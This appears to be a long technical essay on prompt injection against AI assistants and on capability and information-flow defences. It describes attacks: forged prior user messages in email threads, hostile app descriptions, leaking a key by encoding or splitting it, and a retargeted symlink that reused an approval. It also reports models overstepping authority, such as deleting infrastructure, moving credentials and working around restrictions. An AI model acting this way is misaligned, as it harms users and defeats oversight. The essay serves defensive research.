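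Opus 5's result in the browser is impressive, but it can't establish that the true rate of successful attacks is zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, seeing no successes would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Attackers also choose their attacks deliberately. They can send the same email to thousands of people and need it to work on only a few of their assistants.

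### Whether prompt injection is unavoidable

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that better training can't remove the problem entirely. Most defences try to separate instructions from data, so that a model obeys the user and treats an email only as information. But information can make an action appropriate. If an email correctly states that the head of department has approved a refund, an agent that processes refunds should act on it.

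The paper draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, whose information it is, what kind it is, and the conditions under which it may pass. An attacker can lie about any of these. The forged message in Dana's thread, for example, gives a false sender and a false permission.

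The formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent: one where the user agreed to the request in Dana's thread, and one where an attacker invented the agreement. Because the agent can't distinguish them, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

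The theorem is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and note that further checks can tell the two apart. Mail could search the user's sent messages and find that the user never wrote the quoted agreement. The phone could also ask the user. A human secretary with the same email and no way to check it would face the same dilemma, so the theorem describes a lack of evidence more than a weakness specific to language models.

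The experiments show that models also fail when they have useful evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant read-only tasks, such as summarizing messages, in 150 scenarios. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send something anyway, and could revise them after seeing what happened. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time.

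This setup favoured the attacker. The assistant's instructions were to decide when sending was appropriate without asking the user first. The attacking model had those instructions and up to 45 tries per scenario. Even so, its first email succeeded 61.4% of the time, so repeated feedback explains only part of the result.

Training against injection didn't help in a related test. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injected instructions, sent an unauthorized email in 88.2% of cases where the incoming message claimed permission, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary Llama model. When the user asked for suspicious messages to be reported, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of them and the ordinary model flagged 89.8%. SecAlign's training may have taught it to recognize the usual form of an attack without improving its judgement of who had authorized what. These results come from one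 model, so they don't show that all such training fails.

Companies that train models to resist injection can reasonably reply that attack rates have fallen a great deal. Anthropic reports that the largest safety gains in Opus 5's agent tests were in resistance to injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. It tests its browser agent against an attacker that combines many techniques known to work. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, where the hostile text comes from the user. Text hidden in emails, web pages and tool results remained much more effective.

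The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), concludes that training a model to give trusted instructions more weight reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. It also warns that existing studies use different agents, attacks and measures of success. Training can make successful attacks rare, which helps users a lot even if it can't rule them out.

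If the assistant has no reference to Bank, p in the theorem is zero for every payment, whether or not the user really agreed to it. The assistant can't carry out the attack, but it also can't make a legitimate payment until the user grants access. For the reply to Dana, p has to be above zero, so the user still depends on the model's judgement, further checks, or a chance to read the reply before it is sent.

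### Misuse without an attacker

A model can misuse a reference even if nobody is trying to deceive it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 cases in which a colleague made two requests in an email. The user had authorized the first, such as updating a tracker, but not the second, which was to send a message to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

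In another test, users delegated one kind of task in ordinary language, and a sender later asked for something outside that task. Three models complied between 30% and 36% of the time when they had seen no earlier requests. After seeing a few legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 7% of the time, while the other two still complied about 24% of the time. An assistant may therefore be most likely to overstep when it has just started working for someone.

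Persistence can also lead a model to take actions users haven't authorized. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card that Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, and that OpenAI attributed the increase to greater persistence. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

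Newer models can do much better on a particular test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the model behaved badly in simulations run by outside evaluators and described in the same card.

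References limit the damage from these failures too. Suppose Calendar doesn't respond while the assistant is answering Dana. An assistant that can see the screen and search the mailbox might work out the user's appointments from old invitations. An assistant with only the three facets has nowhere else to look and has to report the problem.

The facets help much less if the model misunderstands. It might offer Dana an hour free on the calendar but in the middle of the night, or accept an invitation the user wanted to decline. The reply facet would allow either reply.

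### Limiting the deputy to shared rights

Another proposal is to limit a deputy to rights that everyone who delegated the work also has. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam applies this to chains in which a person instructs an agent, which passes work to another agent. If C₁ is the set of capabilities held by the first party, C₂ the set held by the second, and so on, the last agent's authority is their intersection:

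authority = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose the user's assistant passes a booking to a restaurant agent that also works for thousands of other people. That agent may be able to read all its customers' bookings, but while it works for this user, it can read only the bookings this user can read, and expired capabilities give it no access. This limit stops one customer from using the agent to reach another customer's data.

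In Hardy's example, the user could write to the output file but not to STAT or BILL, while the compiler could write to all three. Restricting the compiler to the intersection of their rights would have left it with only the output file. That would have protected BILL from the debugging output, but it would also have prevented the compiler from recording its statistics or updating the bill. A deputy sometimes needs rights that its caller lacks, and it must then be able to use them separately for its own purposes, which references allow but a single intersection for the whole job does not.

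Prompt injection exposes a larger gap, because the author of the hostile text isn't in the chain. When the user asks the assistant to answer Dana, the chain contains only the user and the assistant. The user may read the bank balance and send it to anyone. If the assistant has a broad grant, the intersection of their authority includes both actions, and the forged message in Dana's thread can trigger them. Tallam's design doesn't stop this attack, because it blocks an injected instruction only when the instruction needs authority the chain lacks.

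The design also includes rules that depend on what an agent has already read. For instance, a rule could forbid the agent to send anything outside the company after it has read confidential material. Such a rule might stop the agent from sending out the balance, but it works by tracking information and doesn't rely on the intersection. Tallam's tests cover the policy engine but don't include a live agent under attack.

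The obvious repair is to add to the chain the author of any text the assistant reads. Dana has no rights on the user's phone, so the intersection would be empty. The assistant couldn't read the balance, but it also couldn't look up Thursday's free times or send Dana a reply.

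## Keeping references in ordinary code instead of the model

Unlike Hardy's compiler, a language model can't reliably keep each reference tied to its purpose, but the software around the model can. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 let the model propose actions while ordinary code holds the references and decides whether each action goes ahead. A sentence in Dana's email can still change what the model proposes, but not the rules the code applies.

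The systems differ in when a model may read text from outsiders. In CaMeL and ACE, a model writes the whole plan before any model reads such text, so hostile text can't change the plan. The other systems let the model read outside text as it works, and they check each program or call it produces. They can handle more kinds of task, but hostile text can influence every choice the checks leave open.

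### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that uses two models. The planning model gets the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that calls the necessary tools. The planning model doesn't read emails, web pages or anything else a tool returns. When the program needs a fact from such text, a second model, the parser, reads the text and returns the fact in a set format, such as a number or a date. The parser has no tools, so the worst a hidden instruction can do is make it return a wrong answer.

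An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes every tool call. It labels each value with its origin, and a value computed from two others carries both labels. Before each call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy, which might forbid emailing a document to an address that came from a web page. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still send out private data in a plausible message.

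CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they aren't object capabilities. They travel with data, and holding a labelled value doesn't give a program the right to use any resource.

For the Dana request, the planning model could write a program like this, using the three facets from earlier and a Calendar function that finds a free gap:

```
thread  = reader.read()
minutes = parse(thread, "How long a meeting does Dana want?", int)
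busy    = times.busy()
slot    = first_gap(busy, minutes)
replier.send("I'm free on Thursday at " + slot)
```

| Value | Where it came from | What hostile text in the thread can do |
|---|---|---|
| `minutes` | The thread, through the parser | Change it to any whole number |
| `busy` | Calendar | Nothing |
| `slot` | The thread and Calendar | Move it to a different gap, or make every gap too short |
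| The reply | The user's request, the thread and Calendar | Change the time it offers |

Suppose the thread contains the forged message in which the user agrees to send a bank balance to an accountant. Even if the parser treats the message as genuine, it can return only a number, and the program has no line that calls Bank. The reply also can't accept a price or promise a deposit, which the three narrow references alone would have allowed.

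The program would resist the forged message even if the interpreter had access to the whole phone. Narrow references still help, because the planning model can make mistakes of its own. It might write a program that picks the wrong Dana or replies to everyone in the address book, and the facets prevent both.

The drawback is that the reply is inflexible. If Dana also asked whether to bring the contract, the reply would not answer that question. The planning model could instead have the parser write the whole reply, but hostile text could then influence every sentence in it.

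*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, the benchmark Alhindi used with seL4. Out of 963 attacks on each model, none succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one succeeded with o4-mini-high. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in the benchmark's four domains. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three domains but only 1.4% in the travel domain. Since it completed 74.3% of travel tasks with o4-mini-high, Gemini's low travel score probably has more to do with how Gemini wrote the programs than with CaMeL's design.

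CaMeL's interpreter attaches labels to values in a program, so, as Odersky and colleagues point out, a label disappears once its value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. This matters for an assistant people talk to all day. If the assistant summarizes Dana's email and the user then asks a follow-up question, the summary may be in the planning model's context without a label showing that it came from Dana's email.

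*Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the choice of Python also makes it hard to establish in advance where information may go, because Python programs can change the types of their values, jump elsewhere when an error occurs, and inspect their own workings. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### Checking the agent's code before it runs

In TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, the agent writes its actions as programs in Scala 3, an existing language with a strict type checker. A type checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs that misuse values, for instance by adding a name to a date. An experimental feature of Scala records in each value's type which references that value can use, so the compiler rejects a program that uses a reference the agent didn't receive or keeps one longer than it should.

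The sketch below applies this to the reply facet.

```
withReplier(danaThread): replier =>
  replier.send("I'm free on Thursday at 2 pm.")   // accepted

val later = withReplier(danaThread): replier =>
  () => replier.send("One more thing")            // rejected
```

The second program tries to store a function that will send a message later. The function's type would have to mention `replier`, which exists only inside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. TACIT thus catches the attempt before anything runs, whereas a caretaker would block the late call only when it was made. Agent programs also can't use features such as unchecked type conversions, which could hide a reference from the checker.

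TACIT protects private data with a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can change the contents only with a pure function, which holds no references and so can't send, save or print anything. If the program prints the wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the agent's model receives only asterisks. A trusted model on the phone could summarize Dana's thread this way without the supplier's cloud model reading it. Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud model itself may be hostile, which suits a third-party assistant whose supplier the user has little reason to trust.

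TACIT gives less protection than CaMeL for unwrapped text. The agent reads the text and then writes more code, so a hostile web page can influence that code. The compiler ensures only that the code stays within the agent's references. If the agent read Dana's thread unwrapped, the forged message could again put any words into the reply.

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a directory of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks, and added 11 requests that asked for secrets outright or under a false pretext. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output in any of the 131 trials, for either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Sonnet also completed 99.2% of tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet without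 the wrapper often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

On AgentDojo, TACIT had the same number of successful attacks as CaMeL, none with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini-high. In the successful attack, the attacker had planted praise for a rival hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the benchmark counts as a success for the attacker.

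With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of workspace tasks against CaMeL's 81.4%, and 47.6% of Slack tasks against 68.6%, so Odersky and colleagues are generous in describing the two systems' task completion as comparable. Having to write Scala doesn't seem to explain the gap, since three models did slightly better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls on simulated customer-service tasks without attacks, and at most 7.9% of their programs needed correcting after a compiler error.

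The type checker can't stop a program from leaking information through its running time, and it can't check what an external program does once the agent starts it. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that the restricted version for agents needs a further proof.

### ACE and hostile applications

A planner that never reads email may still read text written by outsiders, because an assistant needs descriptions of applications to choose between them, and the applications' developers write those descriptions. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each application separately. In one, a ride-hailing application's description contained an instruction to leave a competing application out of any fare comparison. The planner followed the instruction, and the user saw only one fare.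 In another, one application's output made the system report an inflated price for its competitor.

ACE's planner receives only the user's request, not a list of the applications on the device. It makes up abstract applications, such as "document loader" and "text summarizer", and writes a program that uses them. A separate step then matches each abstract application to an installed one. It evaluates each candidate separately, so one application's description can't affect how another is evaluated, although a developer can still exaggerate what their own application does. If several combinations would work, ACE prefers one that needs fewer privileges. It then checks the finished plan against rules about which data may go where, and runs each application in its own container.

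ACE's planning and matching models never read what an application returns. In InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an application's output contains hostile instructions, none of those instructions started another application. The best pair of models, GPT-4o for planning and o3-mini for matching, completed 75.2% of the tasks. GPT-4o in both roles completed only 47.2%, mostly because it often failed to find the right application. ACE also handles only single requests, so a user can't yet revise one with a follow-up such as "Actually, make it Friday."

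### Binding permission to a particular call

The remaining systems let the model read untrusted text and choose its next step, then check the call it proposes. They differ mainly in what they attach permission to.

The attacks that used `send_money` in Alhindi's tests showed that checking permission to use a tool isn't enough. *AGENTCAP* also records where the values in a call came from. Its banking policy marks a payment's recipient as protected, so the system refuses the payment if the account number appears only in text a stranger could have written. If the number also appears in the user's request, the payment can go ahead. A policy can also forbid an agent from holding two particular permissions in the same session, such as reading sensitive data and writing to outsiders.

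On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% for GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero for GPT-5.4. The agents completed about 75% of tasks under attack, almost the same as without the checks. Without attacks, completion fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Progent, a system in which a model writes the rules for each task, stopped about as many attacks on GPT-4o but completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack, because its rules often blocked legitimate values that the model had failed to predict.

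*AGENTCAP* also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused call. With the default settings, an agent loses its write permissions after two refusals and all its permissions after three. This contains an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but an attacker might disable someone's assistant by sending emails that provoke three refusals.

A permission can also go wrong because it names the wrong thing. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published attacks on coding agents to a check that approves a name, such as a file path, before a later step turns that name into a different object. For example, six coding assistants asked users to approve a change to a project file that was a link to a file in the user's home directory, but the approval window showed only the link's name.

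Commey's system, ZTAC, runs the agent in a sandbox whose only exit leads to a broker. The broker finds the object that a request refers to, applies the policy to that object, and checks that the object is still the same when it acts. A person's approval covers only that object and works once. Commey added this rule after finding a flaw in an earlier version. In that version, an agent asked for permission to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer approved. The agent then pointed the link at a file of passwords and used the same approval to read it.

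A similar mistake can happen with email. If the user approves a reply to "the latest thread from Dana", a new message could make a different thread the latest before the assistant replies. A reference to the thread itself would still point to the one the user saw.

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks that assumed the attacker already controlled the agent completely. Two succeeded. Both sent a secret key to a web address the policy allowed, one by encoding the key and the other by splitting it in half. ZTAC held 14 more for a person to review. With only a list of allowed tools, 66 attacks succeeded, and adding the kind of sandbox that current coding agents use reduced that to 56.

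ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, partly because it doesn't let programs start other programs. Commey found eight flaws in the system during development, and seven were the same confusion between names and objects that ZTAC was built to prevent. ZTAC has about 3,200 lines of trusted code, compared with a few dozen in the facets for Dana's thread.

### Purpose, delegation and the decision to act

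An assistant may pass part of a task to another agent. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) ties each grant to a holder, a purpose, and specific data types, operations and destinations. The grant also limits how many more times agents may delegate it. An agent can pass on only a narrower grant than its own, and revoking a grant cancels every grant that came from it.

Suppose the assistant asks a second agent to polish its reply to Dana. It could give that agent the draft and permission to return text to the assistant, but not to send email. If the user cancelled the request, the second agent's grant would end too, even if the agent started work later. An ordinary list of allowed tools would let the second agent continue after the cancellation.

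In tests with hostile instructions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44 of 45. DelegateGuard blocked every proposal because each one went beyond the agent's grant. In longer conversations with Qwen, private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacks without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All nine leaks went through comments on a code review, which the agent had permission to post and outsiders could read.

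Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check can prevent such leaks if it uses a message's sender, purpose, data labels and destination but not its content or length. If the check allows a harmless message, it must also allow one full of secrets that matches on those four points. The reply to Dana could leak secrets this way if somebody has taken over Dana's account.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also tried a filter that blocked any message containing the secret data. It stopped every leak but let only 20% of the legitimate tasks succeed, because useful replies often have to contain private information.

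*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes permission even more specific. Under its scheme, CXI, a call needs authorization for its sensitive arguments, its effect, and the decision to make it, and all three authorizations must refer to the same action. For example, an error log may supply the path of a file to repair, but it can't fill in the field that records a manager's approval. If the log contains the word "approved", the agent may quote it in a comment, where it has no effect.

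The authorization for an effect covers exactly what will happen. For a software patch, that means the specific changes to the files, so an agent can't apply the same patch to a different version of the project. The permission to make the call works only once, so an attacker can't cause a second payment by writing that the first one failed. In the Dana request, the thread could supply the meeting's length once a check had confirmed that the number was reasonable, but the recipients and the decision to send a single reply would have to come from the user.

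Checking a call's format can't replace any of this. In 192 test cases, Santos-Grueiro found that format checks alone let an unauthorized action through every time, while CXI let none through. CXI also allowed no unauthorized actions in 400 coding tasks, and agents safely completed 231 of them. In 73 of the remaining tasks the system couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 it didn't authorize the effect, and in 35 the agent acted within its authority but did the task incorrectly.

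Assistants can also change after the user installs them, by learning new skills, writing their own tools or starting copies of themselves. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps the list of actions a model can request separate from the model's authority to carry them out. If a hostile web page leads an assistant to write itself a tool called `send_balance`, the tool joins the list but fails when called, because the assistant still has no reference to Bank.

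Agent libOS also records each outside action before attempting it. If the phone crashes after Mail has sent the reply but before the assistant gets confirmation, the record shows that the outcome is unknown, so the system doesn't simply send the reply again. Its main tests found no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals out of 119. The tests with real models covered only 42 runs, and Zhang doesn't treat their results as general rates.

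### Security and completed tasks

The table shows the main results for the systems that reported attack tests. The percentages for CaMeL and TACIT are ranges across AgentDojo's four domains.

| System | What the attacker controls | Test and models | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as reported by Odersky and colleagues | Text that tools return | AgentDojo: Gemini 2.5 Pro; o4-mini-high | 0 of 963; 1 of 963 | 1.4–53.8%; 62.5–81.4% | Extra model calls to parse text |
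| TACIT, Odersky and colleagues | Text that tools return, and the cloud model | AgentDojo: Gemini 2.5 Pro; o4-mini-high | 0 of 963; 1 of 963 | 40.0–64.3%; 47.6–68.6% | Under a second to check a program |
| ACE, Li and colleagues | Applications, with their descriptions and output | InjecAgent: GPT-4o with o3-mini | 0 of 1,054 | 75.2% | Extra model calls to match applications |
| *AGENTCAP* | Retrieved text, tool output and agents' messages | AgentDojo: GPT-4o; GPT-5.4 | 5.09%; 0% | 74.88%; 75.04% | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |
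| ZTAC, Commey | The whole agent and the files it works on | 74 scripted attacks, no model | 2, with 14 held for review | 43 of 46 operations; 4 of 7 workflows | About 4 milliseconds per request |
| DelegateGuard, Tran-Truong and colleagues | Tool output, shared memory and agents' messages | 45 attacked conversations: Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 45 of 45 without an attack | 1–2 microseconds per check |
| CXI, Santos-Grueiro | Any text outsiders can write | 400 coding tasks: open-weight models | None | 231 of 400 | About 0.16 milliseconds per case to hide untrusted text from the model |

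The checks take almost no time compared with running a language model. Extra model calls and unfinished tasks are bigger drawbacks. CXI's small figure applies only to open-weight models, where the operator can stop the model from using untrusted text while it fills in a sensitive argument. The operator can't do this with hosted models, so CXI needs separate calls for reading and writing.

Attack rates are a poor basis for ranking the systems because the tests are so different, and even a result of zero can mean different things. ACE's zero follows from its design. Hostile output never reaches the models that choose applications, so a cleverer email wouldn't change the result. *AGENTCAP*'s zero with GPT-5.4 depends partly on the model. With GPT-4o, the same policies let 5.09% of attacks through because they left an argument unprotected, they failed to label a source as untrusted, or the attacker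 only wanted to change the agent's answer. No attack succeeded through these gaps with GPT-5.4 in this test, but the gaps were still there, and *AGENTCAP* hasn't yet been tested against attackers who adapt to its defences.

The results also depend on good policies. The *AGENTCAP* policies came from the benchmark's own tool descriptions and user tasks, although they were fixed before any attacks were run. A phone would need policies for thousands of applications, and one mistake can let many attacks through. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single outside web address to the permitted destinations for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though DelegateGuard enforced the policy perfectly.

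### When the next step depends on the email

Suppose the user says, "Do whatever Dana asks in that last email." Nobody can write the full plan until something has read the email. CaMeL's planning model could prepare a few branches, such as offering a time if Dana wants to meet and finding a document if Dana wants one. Hostile text in the email could affect which branch runs but couldn't add a new one. If Dana asked for something the planner hadn't foreseen, the system would have to stop or plan again. If the planner read the email to do so, it would lose its protection against hostile text.

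Systems that check each call can let the model read and act on Dana's requests, but they need a way to determine which ones the user meant to approve. *AGENTCAP*'s rule about recipients would block payment of both honest and forged bills if the account number appeared only in Dana's email. The phone could show the user the number and treat it as trusted once the user approves it. People might accept this for a payment, but not for every step of an ordinary task.

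### Wrong values in permitted calls

Even a call that passes every check can contain the wrong information. In the CaMeL program for Dana, hostile text can change the meeting's length and therefore the time the assistant offers. TACIT's compiler wouldn't catch a wrong time either, because Odersky and colleagues aim to prevent unauthorized actions and leaks of private data, not mistakes.

A narrower interface would let ordinary code catch some of these errors. The powerbox could replace the reply facet with one that accepts only a time, checks Calendar to confirm the user is free then, and puts the time into a fixed sentence. The assistant could no longer offer a time when the user is busy or agree to a price. It also couldn't answer Dana's question about the contract, so the user would have to decide whether the added safety is worth that loss.

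### Interfaces that are too coarse

All these systems must determine what a call will do. This is easy for a payment with separate fields for recipient and amount, but harder for a shell command, a database query or a piece of code, whose effects depend on how another program interprets it. Even structured tools take considerable work. Santos-Grueiro wrote policies for 24 tools with 149 fields, and a first review found 18 problems, nine of them serious.

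Operating an application through its screen is worse still. A tap at a screen position is a name in Commey's sense, because it refers to whatever button is there when the tap arrives. If the window changes after the assistant takes its screenshot, a tap meant for "Cancel" may land on "Pay". A check would have to identify the button at the moment of the tap and determine what pressing it will do. The application has this information, but the operating system often doesn't.

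Labels are also much less useful for screen contents. A screenshot of an inbox mixes the user's words with text from many senders, and if the whole image gets one label, the system has to treat all of it as untrusted. Mail could supply the sender and text of each message separately, but its developers would then have done much of the work needed to offer a proper facet.

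## Where data can go once the model has read it

A reference determines what an assistant can read, but not where that information goes afterwards. Once Dana's thread and Thursday's busy times are in the model's context, any part of them can end up in anything the assistant writes. Controlling this flow of information is a separate problem from controlling access, and it is much harder with a language model than with ordinary code.

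### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program could harm the customer by giving wrong results or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong results, a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

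Restricting what a service can access doesn't stop it from leaking the data its customer gave it. A service with a memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can also write the data to its owner's files, send a message to one of its owner's programs, or hide some of the data in the bill. More subtly, it can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel because it was never meant to carry information.

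Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must keep nothing between calls, and any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. The customer must also determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, for example by calculating the bill from the program owner's published specifications. Blocking covert channels completely can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting how much they can carry, which takes fewer.

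A cloud assistant breaks these rules from the start, because it sends what it reads to its supplier's server, which can store it. The reply to Dana, like the bill, has to exist and can carry more information than it should.

### Boebert's argument and the reply

In 1984, Boebert argued that a plain capability machine can't stop secrets from leaking, even between programs on the same computer. The argument concerned the *-property, a military rule that a program may not write to anything less secret than its own clearance. A companion rule forbids a program to read anything more secret than its clearance. Together, the two rules should keep secrets from moving to lower levels of secrecy.

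Miller and colleagues describe Boebert's attack in *Capability Myths Demolished*. The attack involves two areas of memory, Low and High, and a program at each level. The low program can read and write Low. The high program can read both areas but write only to High.

1. The low program takes its reference for writing to Low and stores it in Low.
2. The high program reads Low, as the rules allow, and finds the reference there.
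3. The high program reads a secret from High and uses the reference to write it to Low.
4. The low program reads the secret.

Boebert showed that if references can travel wherever data can, permission to read something can turn into permission to write to it, even when nobody forges a reference and each step is allowed.

The reply is that nearly all capability systems keep references and data apart. The high program can be allowed to read data from Low but not references, so the second step fails. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that any capability system that controls the two separately can enforce both confinement and the *-property. Miller and Shapiro give a working example, a pair of facets that share one stored number. The low program can only write the number and the high program can only read it, so only numbers pass between them, from low to high. Boebert later described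 the 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

Boebert's result still holds for systems that can't distinguish references from data, so the problem remains for an assistant that holds tokens.

Miller and Shapiro's reply leaves out covert channels and applies only to programs that the customer starts in an environment the customer controls. They compare this to buying a calculator in a box with no wires coming out of it. A customer has no such assurance with a cloud assistant, which runs on servers that someone else controls.

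The Dana request requires some information to get from the user's calendar to Dana, so even perfect confinement would be the wrong goal. The device needs a way to share a free hour with Dana without revealing the rest of the calendar.

### Counting what a facet can reveal

One way to limit what the model can leak is to limit what it learns. Suppose Calendar's facet divides Thursday from 9:00 to 17:00 into half-hour slots and returns "free" or "busy" for each. The 16 slots allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible replies, so one reply reveals at most 16 bits, where a bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. If the facet is the model's only source, nothing the model computes from the reply can contain more information about the calendar than the reply did, however the model behaves.

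The `makeFreeBusy` sketch from earlier isn't this strict, because it returns the exact start and end of every event. Even if Calendar merged overlapping events and rounded the times to the minute, the same eight hours could reveal up to 480 bits, one for each minute. Full calendar access has no such cap, because the calendar can hold any number of notes, and a single 500-character note takes up 4,000 bits in an ordinary text encoding.

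Repeated queries raise the total.

| What the assistant asks for | Most it can learn |
|---|---|
| Thursday, once | 16 bits |
| Five weekdays, once each | 80 bits |
| 260 weekdays, once each | 4,160 bits |
| Thursday, 48 times during the day | 768 bits |

The last figure is a worst case, because repeating a query reveals nothing new if the calendar hasn't changed. If it has changed, frequent queries also reveal roughly when the user made or cancelled an appointment.

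Letting the assistant choose the questions is more dangerous. Suppose a facet answers any yes-or-no question about the text of an event's note. Five questions are enough to identify one character from an alphabet of 32, so 500 questions can reveal a 100-character note. The powerbox should therefore fix the question as well as the day, and limit the number of calls. The limit also has to cover all the supplier's instances together, since the supplier could combine their answers.

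The same arithmetic applies to what leaves the phone. If the reply can contain any text, it can include all 16 slots and the rest of the thread. With the fixed-sentence facet described earlier, the assistant can only offer one of 16 starting times or say that no time is free. That makes 17 possible replies, so Dana can learn only slightly more than four bits from the wording. Lampson made the same point about the bill, which the customer could restrict until it carried only "a few bits or tens of bits".

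A limit on the number of bits doesn't account for how sensitive they are. If Dana already suspects that the user has a job interview at two o'clock, one bit is enough to strengthen that suspicion considerably. Many tasks also need far more than 16 bits. An assistant can't summarize a contract from a grid of yes-or-no answers, so the device needs some way to keep track of the contract's text after the model has read it.

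### Why labels spread through a model

Information-flow labels are marks that travel with data and limit where the data, or anything derived from it, may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds: confidentiality labels, which list the people who may read the data, and integrity labels, which record whether an outsider might have influenced it.

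When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result, and if either piece is untrusted, so is the result. For the reply to Dana, the thread's readers are the user and Dana, but only the user may read the calendar:

readers of the reply = {user, Dana} ∩ {user} = {user}

A policy that sends messages only to permitted readers would therefore block the reply, even if it just said "I'm free at two."

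Ordinary code can often avoid such strict labels. If a program copies the sender's name from an email and never reads the rest, the name doesn't need the label of the rest. A language model doesn't allow this separation, because anything in its context may affect any word it produces, even if that text never appears in the output. Costa and colleagues therefore start from the cautious rule that everything the model writes takes the combined label of its whole context.

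One private or untrusted item is then enough to restrict the rest of the conversation. If the user asks for their bank balance in the morning, every later message carries the balance's label, even a dinner invitation. If the assistant reads one email from a stranger, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, so a policy that allows important actions only when the decision is trusted will block all such actions.

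Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacks. The middle column shows results for an ordinary agent that follows the cautious rule, and the last column shows results for FIDES, the system they built to reduce the problem.

| Domain | Tasks completed without checks | With whole-context labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
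| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The cautious rule made the agent nearly useless on Slack tasks, almost all of which it had previously completed. Travel tasks did not suffer the same drop because the policy let many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as no private information got out.

### FIDES

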